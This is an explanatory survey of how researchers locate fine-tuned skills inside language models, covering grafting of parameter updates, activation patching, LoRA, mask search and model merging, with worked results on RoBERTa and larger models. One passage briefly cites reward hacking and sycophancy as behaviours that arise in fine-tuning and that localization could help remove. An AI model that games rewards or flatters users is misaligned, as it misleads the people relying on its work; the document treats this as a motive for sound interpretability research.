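# Where a fine-tuned skill is stored in a language model: grafting parameter updates, causal tracing and knowledge editing

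## What fine-tuning changes and what it means to locate a skill

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its makers train it by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the predictions are good. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of these adjustments that gives a finished model something new, such as the ability to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, a fact it lacked, or a habit of following instructions. Since researchers can compare the numbers before and after fine-tuning, it seems they should be able to say where in the model the new skill is stored. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) named this problem skill localization in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They also noted that the natural first guess is that a skill is spread through the whole model.

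Several methods can now be used to look for where a fine-tuned skill is stored, but their results do not always agree, partly because "where" covers at least three different questions. Telling these questions apart takes some knowledge of what is inside a model.

### Parameters, activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. They stay fixed after training, whatever text a user enters. Activations are the numbers the model computes while making a prediction from a particular text, so they differ from text to text. In the formula y = 3x, the 3 is a parameter, and the 15 you get when x is 5 is an activation.

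Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position, and at each position the model keeps a running list of numbers, a vector (12,288 numbers long in GPT-3). At the start this vector encodes only the token itself. It then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running vector the residual stream and stressed how simple it is: at any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. If h is the stream, and one leaves out a rescaling step, layer number n does this:

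h after layer n = h before layer n + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds its output to the running sum of earlier layers' outputs, so an early layer's contribution stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Information that layer 3 supplied may still be visible at layer 20, so finding it at layer 20 does not show which layer supplied it.

The two outputs in the formula come from two kinds of component. One kind, the attention head, moves information from one token position to another. A head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of that position's value in the head's output, which the head adds to the stream at the current position. The head's parameters are four matrices, used to compute the queries,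 keys, values and output, while the shares are activations.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (the original one replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. The word is also used more loosely, but *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses this definition because neurons at this point often stand for something a person can recognise. Each neuron has its own parameters. Some weights determine which inputs activate it, and others determine what it adds to the stream. An experimenter can therefore copy one neuron, or one head, from one model into another.

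*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" to illustrate how attention heads and MLP layers work together. An attention head gathers information about the separate words at one position, where an MLP layer combines it into a representation of the landmark. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of these models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly describe attention as mostly routing information between positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve facts. This is a tendency, with plenty of exceptions.

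### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the parameter update

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues from the pre-trained values on a smaller and more specific set of examples. The procedure at each step is the same: compute how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the error, and move every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it. The design of the model does not change. The whole effect of fine-tuning is therefore in the parameter update, the fine-tuned values minus the pre-trained ones:

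parameter update = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained)

where θ stands for the full list of parameters. When training may move all of them, the update is as long as the model itself, so for GPT-3 it would hold 175 billion differences. It also holds everything else that training did along the way, such as adapting to quirks of the examples. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, are explicit on this point: they do not assume that a fine-tuned model differs from its base only in the skill under study.

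Storing a full update for every task is expensive, which is why Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W(new) = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with r very small. Every column of the product BA is a mixture of the same r columns, which is what "low-rank" means. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows and r = 4, training adjusts 98,304 numbers instead of about 151 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pre-trained model. Afterwards, one can add BA to W and run the result like any other model. Hu and colleagues used r = 4 and adapted only the query and value matrices, which cut the file they had to store for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

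LoRA also shows that the location of an update depends partly on which weights people choose to train. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights and froze the MLP layers. In a model trained that way, no search will find the new skill in the MLP parameters, no matter how heavily the model relies on the MLP layers when it uses the skill.

### Three questions about location

Where a model carries a piece of information during a run is a question about its activations. The usual test is activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another and checks how the output changes. Causal tracing is one form of activation patching.

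One can instead ask which parameter changes during fine-tuning produced the new behaviour. To test a set of parameters, one copies their fine-tuned values into the pre-trained model and leaves the rest at their pre-trained values. Panigrahi and colleagues call this grafting.

One can also ask where the behaviour could be changed. Any intervention that works counts as an answer, whether or not it resembles what training did. One example is knowledge editing, which rewrites a few weights directly so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt.

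These questions may have different answers. Sun and colleagues give a reason why this could be true of carrying and writing: a part can look decisive during a run because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier parts, while its own parameters contain little of the skill. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, argue that where a model carries a fact is also a different question from where best to intervene to change it. They suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," a hypothesis they leave to others to test. If it is right, a successful edit to one layer is weak evidence that the model was using that layer to store the fact.

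In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the parameters of two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and repeatedly identified the components that each task depended on. These components changed during training, far more among the attention components than in the MLP layers. They changed considerably even for a task on which the model already scored above 85% before fine-tuning. Even an accurate account of which components a task depends on before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to where the skill will be afterwards.

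### Sufficient and necessary

Claims about where a skill is stored also need a standard of proof, and two are common. A part of the model is sufficient if transferring it alone produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour is lost without it, even when everything else is transferred. Panigrahi and colleagues claim sufficiency when they report that grafting a few thousand fine-tuned values onto the pre-trained model nearly recovers the fine-tuned model's performance. Those values still rely on the millions of pre-trained parameters around them.

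Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. If an output needs both of two components, disabling either one destroys the behaviour, but restoring only one to a broken run doesn't bring it back, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. If either component is enough on its own, both are sufficient and neither is necessary. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this second case with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so an investigator who removes one rock at a time will wrongly conclude that neither had anything to do with it.

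### A toy model

A small model shows how far the answers can differ. It has three parameters, a, b and c, and a relay d that adds them and multiplies the sum by a weight of its own, which is 1 both before and after fine-tuning. The behaviour appears when the relay's output is at least 1. Before fine-tuning, (a, b, c) is (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0 and the behaviour is absent. Fine-tuning changes the parameters to (1, 1, 0), so the output becomes 2 and the behaviour appears.

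| Intervention | Output of d | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, graft a | 1 | yes |
| Pre-trained model, graft b | 1 | yes |
| Pre-trained model, graft everything except a | 1 | yes |
| Pre-trained model, graft c | 0 | no |
| Pre-trained model, set c to 1 by hand | 1 | yes |
| Pre-trained model, graft d's weight | 0 | no |
| Pre-trained model, replace d's activation with its fine-tuned value | 2 | yes |
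| Fine-tuned model, set c to −2 by hand | 0 | no |

Training stored the behaviour in both a and b, increasing each by 1 and leaving every other parameter unchanged. Grafting either one alone is sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, so neither is necessary. A search for the smallest sufficient region would therefore return one of them more or less arbitrarily. If it returned a, the experiment would be sound, but it would be wrong to conclude that the skill is in a alone.

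Editing c can also change the behaviour, even though fine-tuning left c at 0. Setting c to 1 in the pre-trained model produces the behaviour, but grafting c does not, because grafting copies over the same 0. Setting c to −2 in the fine-tuned model removes the behaviour, while a and b keep their fine-tuned values.

During a run, d carries the decisive information. Copying d's activation from the fine-tuned model into the pre-trained one restores the behaviour, and copying it the other way removes the behaviour, so d is both sufficient and necessary by the standards of activation patching. No single parameter does as well. Yet grafting d's weight has no effect, because that weight is the same in both models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same effect in a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron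 turns the combination into the answer. Patching in the neuron's output alone restores the answer, because that output already reflects the head's contribution.

The example is this neat partly because its threshold is all-or-nothing. If the experimenter measured the relay's output directly, removing *a* from the fine-tuned model would lower it from 2 to 1, and *a*'s contribution would be clear. Mueller grants that effects in real networks are often additive in this way, and that nobody had yet demonstrated a true two-rocks case in a large language model. But researchers usually bring back a threshold by picking a cut-off above which a component counts as part of the mechanism, and a component with a capable substitute can fall below it. The toy model also has only one relay and one input, whereas a real skill has to work across many prompts, and different parts may matter for different prompts.

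Which question a method answers matters in practice. Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, including reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so anyone explaining a fine-tuned model needs to know which changes produced them. Engineers who want to combine skills from several fine-tuned models need to know which parameters to take from each. Sun and colleagues used their location scores to choose these parameters, and got better average results than with the other merging methods they tried. The question probably matters most when removing a behaviour or checking that it is gone. In the toy model, no test of the output would detect the behaviour after c was set to −2, but later fine-tuning that happened to move c back towards zero would restore it.

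## Finding a small set of fine-tuned parameters that is enough for the task

Grafting can test whether a given set of parameter changes is enough for a skill, but the experimenter has to choose the set first, and a model with 85 million adjustable parameters has far too many possible sets to try one by one. In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues used gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the model, to choose the set. They worked with small models that sort texts into categories, so their results are best treated as an early demonstration. There is less evidence on whether anything similar holds for large models that write text.

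### How the search works

A mask m has one entry for every parameter, which is 1 if the parameter belongs to the region and 0 if it doesn't. The grafted model is then

θ(grafted) = θ(pre-trained) + m × (θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained))

with the multiplication done entry by entry. The goal is a mask that makes the grafted model's error on the task as small as possible while having at most s ones:

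minimise Loss(θ(grafted)) over all m with at most s ones

Gradient descent makes small adjustments, and no small adjustment turns a 0 into a 1. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore let the entries take values in between during the search. They also gave the search a starting mask, m₀, which marks the parameters that moved most during fine-tuning. Each parameter gets a new adjustable number S, and the sigmoid function σ(S) = 1/(1 + e^(−S)) squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

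m = m₀ × (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − m₀) × σ(S)

When σ(S) is close to 0, m is the same as m₀. When it rises towards 1 for a parameter, that parameter's entry flips, so the search removes the parameter from the region if it was in m₀ and adds it if it wasn't. To keep the final mask close to m₀, the search starts with σ(S) near 0 everywhere and stops after 100 gradient steps.

By the chain rule, the push to include a parameter is proportional to minus the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter, times the change fine-tuning made to it. So the search favours parameters whose fine-tuning change would reduce the grafted model's loss. These changes are tiny, and the sigmoid is almost flat where its output is near 0, which is probably why the learning rate had to be as large as ten million.

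In the main experiments, the starting mask held the 0.001% of parameters that had changed most in fine-tuning (about 850), and the final region could hold up to 0.01% (fewer than 8,500). The search itself could therefore choose up to nine tenths of the final region.

### What the grafts recovered

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model that fills in blanks in a text, separately on 13 tasks. They mostly did this by turning each task into a blank to fill. For example, one can add "It was" and a blank after a film review, then compare the probabilities of a favourable and an unfavourable word. They trained on 4,096 examples per category in the main runs and repeated each run on five random samples of the data. They kept the table of word vectors frozen.

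Two of the tasks were SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence from a film review is favourable, and QNLI, which tests whether it can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a given question. On SST-2, the fully fine-tuned model was right 92.3% of the time and the grafted model 92.4%. On QNLI, the figures were 88.0% and 84.7%. Averaged over the tasks, grafted models scored 0.7 points lower than fully fine-tuned ones when the input was a single sentence and 3.4 points lower when it was a pair.

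On every task, the grafts kept more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's score. This slightly overstates their success, because a model that guesses already gets half of QNLI right, so a better measure is the share of the improvement that survives. Grafting a random 0.01% of the parameters should leave the pre-trained model almost unchanged, and it gave 50.7% on QNLI. If we take this as the starting point, fine-tuning added 37.3 points and the learned region recovered 34.0 of them, or 91%. On SST-2, where the random graft scored 77.8%, the region recovered the whole improvement. With only 64 training examples per category, the grafts kept less than 95% of the fine-tuned score on some tasks. On TREC, which sorts questions by type, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 93.1% and the grafted model's was 86.8%.

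The grafted and fine-tuned models also gave the same answer on 95.3% of SST-2 test examples and 88.9% of QNLI test examples. Given their accuracies, they would have agreed on about 86% and 76% if their mistakes were unrelated. The higher agreement is some evidence that the graft reproduces what this particular fine-tuned model does. But two models trained separately on the same task will also share many mistakes, because some examples are hard for both, so the useful comparison would be how often a second fine-tuned model agrees with the first.

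For most tasks, the regions lay mainly in the middle layers. Most of their parameters belonged to the computation of attention values, the first matrix of the MLP layers, or the rescaling step before or after each component. More training data required larger regions, though not in proportion. With up to 50,000 examples per category, roughly ten times as many, a region of 0.03% of the parameters was enough to stay above 95%.

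Panigrahi and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small, which does generate text, on the same sorts of classification task. The grafted regions had to contain 0.05% of its parameters. Grafting reached 88.8% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 90.6% for full fine-tuning. The gap was larger on MNLI, a harder task of judging whether one statement follows from another, where grafting reached 67.6% and full fine-tuning reached 72.3%.

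### Calibration

The grafted models were much better than the fine-tuned ones at one thing, which is being confident only when they were likely to be right. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the test answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

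calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

Grafting reduced the fully fine-tuned model's calibration error from 10.2 to 1.0 on QNLI and from 7.4 to 3.1 on SST-2. The fully fine-tuned QNLI model was highly confident on most examples. For comparison, a model that was 98% confident of every answer and right 88% of the time would have an error of 10 points.

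Overfitting explains part of the difference. Full fine-tuning on QNLI reached 88% accuracy on new examples and 100% on the training examples, where near-certain predictions carry no penalty. A graft of a few thousand parameters can't fit the training examples perfectly, and its accuracy on them was only about one point higher than on new examples. Something besides the number of parameters also matters, because LoRA had a calibration error of 8.0 on QNLI with 0.05% of the parameters, while a graft of that size had 1.9. But the LoRA runs used a different optimiser, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the right parameters.

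Good calibration also doesn't show that a graft contains the skill. On SST-2, the random graft had a calibration error of 4.7, lower than the fully fine-tuned model's, but its accuracy was nearly 15 points worse. Some of the calibration benefit may come simply from staying close to the pre-trained model.

### Tasks outside the training data

If the region holds the skill itself and leaves out the quirks of the training examples, the graft should do better than the full model on related tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues took models trained on QNLI and tested them, with no further training, on MNLI and SNLI. These two datasets consist of pairs of statements, and the model had to say whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. (They left out the pairs where neither holds.)

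| Trained on QNLI, tested on: | QNLI | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 88.0 | 65.7 | 62.1 |
| Region grafted (0.01%) | 84.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 |
| Same region, retrained | 87.4 | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| Only biases trained (0.1%) | 87.8 | 60.5 | 57.4 |

The graft did worst of the four on QNLI and best on the other two tasks, by a wide margin on SNLI. Grafting also helped with MPQA, a dataset of opinions from news articles. A model fine-tuned on MPQA classified 74.2% of Yelp reviews correctly, while the graft classified 83.7% correctly. When the new texts were much like the training texts, as with film reviews from SST-2 and IMDb, grafting improved accuracy little or not at all.

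The gain on new tasks may not mean that the search separated the skill from the quirks, because a cruder method, WiSE-FT, gets much of the same benefit. It moves every parameter part of the way back towards its pre-trained value. In the transfer from QNLI, its best setting scored 80.5% on the original task and 79.6% on the new one, against 84.2% and 80.0% for grafting. In one of the other transfers, it beat grafting. Shrinking the whole update may therefore be enough to explain most of the gain on new tasks, and choosing a region would then mainly help preserve accuracy on the original task.

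### Other ways to choose the parameters

Panigrahi and colleagues compared the learned region with several alternatives. A random region did no better than guessing on QNLI. The set of parameters that moved most during fine-tuning, a more natural candidate, did much worse than the learned region at small sizes, so the size of a parameter's change is a poor guide to how much the change matters.

An earlier method called FISH picks the parameters with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the pre-trained model's predictions depend on each parameter. A FISH mask with 0.01% of the parameters reached 90.8% on SST-2, close to the learned region, but 65.1% on QNLI. A mask with 0.1% reached 81.3% on QNLI, though the results varied a lot between runs.

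BitFit fine-tunes only a model's biases, the constants a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. It matched full fine-tuning on SST-2 and came within a fraction of a point of it on QNLI. But when Panigrahi and colleagues copied the biases from a fully fine-tuned model onto the pre-trained one, the resulting model performed poorly. The biases can therefore hold the skill when only they are trained, but full fine-tuning stores it elsewhere.

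Grafting also resembles work on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the 2018 proposal that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task on its own. Researchers there set all the weights outside the subnetwork to zero and retrain the rest. Panigrahi and colleagues zeroed weights without retraining, and the model failed even when it kept 90% of its parameters. This is consistent with the 0.01% result because grafting keeps the other weights at their pre-trained values, which zeroing erases.

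Panigrahi and colleagues also went back to the pre-trained model and trained only the parameters in the learned region. Accuracy on QNLI rose from 84.7% to 87.4%, and the calibration error stayed low, at 2.0. They took this as a sign that the region forms a meaningful subnetwork, but later work makes that inference doubtful. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) trained randomly chosen parameters in the attention layers of OPT, a family of text-generating models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, training a random 0.01% gave an average score of 76.1 on 11 datasets, against 75.8 for training everything, and even 0.001% gave 75.2. In a smaller version, about the size of RoBERTa-base, training a random 0.01% gave 60.6, against 62.4 for training everything.

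A random region does badly when it receives values from a fully fine-tuned model but well when it is trained by itself, because training moves a few parameters much further when the rest are frozen. Xu and Zhang found that their sparsest masks needed learning rates of up to 0.1, far above normal, and that the parameters trained under them ended up further from their pre-trained values. Retraining a region therefore shows that the skill could be stored there. Only grafting, which leaves the fine-tuned values unchanged, gives evidence about where full fine-tuning put it.

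### Why the optimiser matters

All these results come from models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW instead, on SST-2 and QNLI, they could no longer find a small region of parameters that did well. The two optimisers reached similar accuracy, and they didn't explain why the results differed.

SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the error with respect to that parameter. AdamW also divides each step by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 1, another has a gradient of 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.01. On the first step, SGD moves the first parameter by 0.01 and the second by 0.00001, while AdamW moves both by about 0.01. Over many steps, SGD concentrates most of the change in the parameters with large gradients, whereas AdamW changes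 many parameters by similar amounts. If the skill is the sum of a huge number of small changes, no set of a few thousand parameters will be enough for the task.

Experiments in other settings fit this account. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that, under reinforcement learning, optimisers with this per-parameter scaling changed roughly a tenth of a model's parameters, while those without it changed about 0.01%. The total distance the parameters move may matter too. When Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on very few examples in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's.

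Panigrahi and colleagues recovered small regions under AdamW by adding an L1 penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + 0.001 × Σ |θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained)|

The penalty pulls every parameter back towards its pre-trained value, just as strongly for a tiny change as for a large one. A change remains only if it reduces the task loss by more than it increases the penalty, so the many changes that contribute very little go back to zero.

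This result limits what the main finding means. The task, model and accuracy were much the same under both optimisers, but only one left a small sufficient region. Whether a skill has a compact location therefore depends partly on the training run. AdamW is also the standard optimiser for language models, so a typical fine-tuned model may have no such region unless it is trained with a penalty that creates one. Scaling alone doesn't fully explain this, though, because AdamW did leave small regions without any penalty when the model learned eight tasks at once.

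### Does the search itself teach the task?

One objection to this method is that the search for a mask may create the skill rather than find it, because the search uses the labelled training examples. If the fine-tuning changes were replaced with random ones, about half of them would happen to reduce the error slightly. A search using the labels would keep those and discard the rest. The resulting model would be better at the task, even though the random changes contained no information about it.

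Earlier work shows that this is a serious possibility. *Piggyback* (2018) adapted a fixed network to new tasks by learning only which weights to switch off. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) used the phrase "masking is training" and reported a mask that brought an untrained network to nearly 40% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) used a better search method to find masks that let a network with random weights match the performance of a trained one.

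In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) used RoBERTa-base, the same model that Panigrahi and colleagues studied. They learned which weights to set to zero and left the rest unchanged. The masked model scored 94.5% on SST-2, against 95.0% for fine-tuning, and 92.4% on QNLI, against 92.9%. It contained no fine-tuned values, so the choice of mask must have supplied the skill.

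Zhao and colleagues could delete any weight in most of the network, and a deletion is a large change. The grafting search can only accept or refuse the small change that fine-tuning made, for at most 8,500 parameters, and it has 100 steps. These limits make learning through the mask harder, but I doubt they prevent it. Choosing 8,500 parameters out of 85 million takes about 125,000 bits of information, compared with about 8,000 bits for the labels of the QNLI training set, so the search can have many options even when the region is tiny.

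The random-region control doesn't settle this either, because it involves no search. The FISH result is better evidence. FISH chooses parameters by Fisher information, which depends on the square of the gradient, so it measures how much a parameter matters but not which direction it should move. A mask chosen this way can't pick out the changes that happen to help. Grafting the fine-tuned values for those parameters still recovered about 90% of the improvement on SST-2, and about 80% on QNLI with the larger region, so most of that recovery must come from the values themselves.

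The objection looks weak for SST-2. For QNLI at 0.01%, the learned region beat the FISH region by almost 20 points, and it is unclear how much of this gap came from finding the right changes and how much from learning during the search. A direct test would be to shuffle the fine-tuning changes among the parameters and run the same search again. If the shuffled version failed, the model could not be learning the task from the search itself.

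### One region among many

Even if the search adds nothing, the region it returns may not be the only one that works. The toy model had two such regions, and real models seem to have similar redundancy on a large scale. On SST-2, the FISH region did almost as well as the learned one, although the two shared only 9.2% of their combined parameters. Zhao and colleagues also got different masks from different random starting points, with similar performance.

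Panigrahi and colleagues report that the regions they found from different training samples of the same task overlap heavily. This suggests that their procedure is stable, but a stable procedure could pick the same region each time even if many others would work. The experiments show that these few thousand changes are sufficient for the task, but not that they are necessary.

Fine-tuning changes can be even more redundant in large generative models. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed a random 90% of the changes from models fine-tuned for mathematics, programming and following instructions, and the models lost little performance. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, they could remove 99%. After dropping a share p of the changes, they divided the rest by 1 − p, so removing 99% made each remaining change 100 times as large. Each layer adds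 up many such changes, and this rescaling keeps the expected total the same. Without it, dropping even 30% or 40% noticeably hurt the results.

Because of that enlargement, this isn't strictly grafting, and 1% is a hundred times 0.01%. But it shows that a small part of an update can be enough for a skill even when it doesn't matter where that part is, since almost any random sample would have worked.

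### Evidence from larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 0.01% experiment on a large generative model. Researchers have mostly studied larger parts of such models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled random subsets of attention heads and used the results to identify the heads each ability depends on. These heads were necessary but not sufficient, so the study doesn't show what would be enough to transfer an ability.

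*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent experiment most similar to grafting. Lee, Yu and colleagues took models of 3 to 14 billion parameters trained in reasoning and copied a block of neighbouring layers, between 15% and 35% of the total, into versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 3.2, 4.2 and 5.1 points on average. Copying blocks of the same width that did not overlap with the original block lowered accuracy.

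Their way of choosing the block largely avoids the objection about mask search. They compared the activations of each reasoning model with those of its base model and picked the layers whose relation to the rest of the network had changed most, without testing any grafts. They also chose only one position and one width, which leaves little room for the selection itself to learn the task. As with RoBERTa, the size of the weight changes was not a useful guide, and blocks chosen by it did worse in all 18 comparisons.

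Those tests grafted layers onto instruction-tuned models. For OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training snapshots, Lee and colleagues also grafted layers onto the original base model, which is closer to what was done with RoBERTa. Copying seven layers from a snapshot taken after 20,000 steps raised accuracy on one set of problems by 14.6 points, while copying the same layers from the end of training raised it by only 8.0. The full model kept improving on the harder problem sets between those two snapshots, so a block of layers that carries much of a skill early in training may carry less of it alone once the other layers have changed too.

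## Combining located regions and moving them between models

A region that is enough for one task may still not be a separable part of the model. If a region is separable, grafting it together with another task's region should give a model that can do both tasks, and putting it into a different model should give that model the skill. Researchers have tested both predictions on regions ranging from a few thousand parameters to whole blocks of layers.

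### Eight tasks in one model

Panigrahi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on eight classification tasks at once. The resulting model did about as well on each task as a model trained on that task alone. They then ran their mask search on this model once per task, starting from an empty region each time. All eight regions take their values from the same fine-tuned model, so a parameter in two regions has the same value in both, and one can combine regions without conflict.

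To compare regions i and j, they divided the number of shared parameters by the size of one region:

overlap = parameters in both i and j / parameters in j

If region i has 8,000 parameters, region j has 4,000 and they share 400, the overlap is 10% of region j and 5% of region i. Most pairs of regions overlapped very little, though the overlap was somewhat higher for similar tasks, such as SST-2 and CR, which both consist of reviews.

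Low overlap between two tasks' regions is limited evidence that the tasks use separate skills, because even two regions for the same task can be almost disjoint, as the FISH comparison showed. The amount of overlap also depends on how the regions are searched for. When Panigrahi and colleagues started every search from the parameters that had changed most in training, the regions overlapped more because the searches shared a starting set.

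*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) provides a more extreme case, in which two regions concern the same fact but have almost no components in common. Its masks select the neurons and attention heads that a model needs for a single fact, such as the capital of a country, when the question comes in a particular format. For the same fact in two formats, the shared components made up on average 5% of the combined set for neurons and 0.6% for attention heads, even when the searches were free to choose the same ones. Spare copies can't fully explain this, because the selected components were necessary as well as sufficient. Perhaps each mask mostly captures how the model gets from one question format to the answer.

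A better test of separability is what the grafts do. Panigrahi and colleagues measured how much of the eight-task model's improvement a graft recovers:

relative gain = (grafted accuracy − pre-trained accuracy) / (eight-task accuracy − pre-trained accuracy)

A value of 0 means the graft didn't improve performance on the task, and 1 means it recovered the whole improvement. Grafting one task's region helped with that task and a few close relatives, but not with the rest. Some benefits went only one way. The region for MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, helped with QQP, which asks the same about pairs of questions, but the QQP region didn't help with MRPC. The region for QNLI also helped with QQP, presumably because both involve questions. A region found for one task may therefore hold a skill that is broader or narrower than the task's name suggests.

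They then combined the regions for the tasks in each of five groups. The combined grafts kept around 70% of the improvement on the group's tasks and related ones, but did little for other tasks. This surprised them, since each region had been found using only its own task. Ten more gradient steps on the group's joint error raised the share of improvement kept to around 80%.

This is good evidence that the regions are partly separable. Some of the missing improvement may come from interactions between parameters. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and fine-tuning changes a from 1 to 2 and b from 1 to 3. The full update raises the multiplier from 1 to 6, a gain of 5. Grafting a alone gives a gain of 1 and grafting b alone gives a gain of 2, so the remaining 2 appears only when both are grafted. Such interactions are probably common in transformers, because later layers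 work on the outputs of earlier ones, so there is no general reason to expect the effects of two regions to add up.

### Learning tasks one after another

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Panigrahi and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving each task its own region. They found each region by fine-tuning a separate model on that task. Then they trained a model on QNLI, AG News (which sorts news articles by topic) and SST-2, in that order, updating only the parameters in each task's region that did not belong to an earlier task's region.

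| Accuracy after training on all three tasks | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary training in sequence | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| Training within regions | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

The last row describes three different grafted models. To test a task, Panigrahi and colleagues grafted only its own region and those of the tasks before it, and reset every other parameter to its pre-trained value. Later training therefore could not have affected the QNLI result, whatever the regions contained. The results show that each region has enough capacity for its task. But Xu and Zhang also got good results from training random parameters, so we would need a control with random regions to show that the located ones matter here. The method also requires someone to specify which task each input belongs to. Panigrahi and colleagues leave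 open whether grafting could produce a single model that does well on the whole sequence.

### Merging separately trained models

Engineers often want to combine models fine-tuned from the same base, but the regions can conflict because two models may have different values for the same parameter. In *Localize-and-Stitch*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) adapted the grafting search to this problem. They replaced the starting mask with a penalty on the size of the region, and found regions of 1% of the parameters that kept about 99% of the fine-tuned performance across twelve language tasks. They then grafted the regions from several models onto the base model, and the merged models performed better than those from the other merging methods they tried.

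Most pairs of regions shared less than 5% of their combined parameters. Four sentiment tasks overlapped more, and their changes to the shared parameters pointed in almost exactly the same direction. That is better evidence of a shared skill than overlap alone, because two tasks could also need opposite changes to the same parameter. QNLI and MNLI do conflict, because simply averaging the two models noticeably hurts both tasks. When He and colleagues merged only the regions, performance fell as the regions grew and overlapped more. But larger regions also add more changes overall, so overlap may not be the only cause.

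Their search needs as few as eight examples per category. That is hardly enough to teach the task, which is some evidence that the search doesn't supply the skill itself. But their regions are a hundred times as large as the 0.01% regions in the original experiment, and a sufficient region is easier to find when it can be that large.

### Choosing parameters by their activations

One can run two related models on the same text and see where their activations differ, instead of searching for a mask. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* with two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one specialised in mathematics and the other a general assistant. The mathematics model is better at mathematics in English and Chinese but worse at science questions in other languages, and the researchers wanted to restore this lost ability.

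They compared the models channel by channel, where a channel is one output of a weight matrix, computed from one row of that matrix. For each channel, they averaged the absolute difference between the two models' activations over all the tokens in the answers. About 99% of channels had an average difference below 4.5, while a few had much larger differences. For each language and subject, they selected the 1% of channels with the largest average differences and moved the corresponding rows of the mathematics model 40% of the way towards the general model's values.

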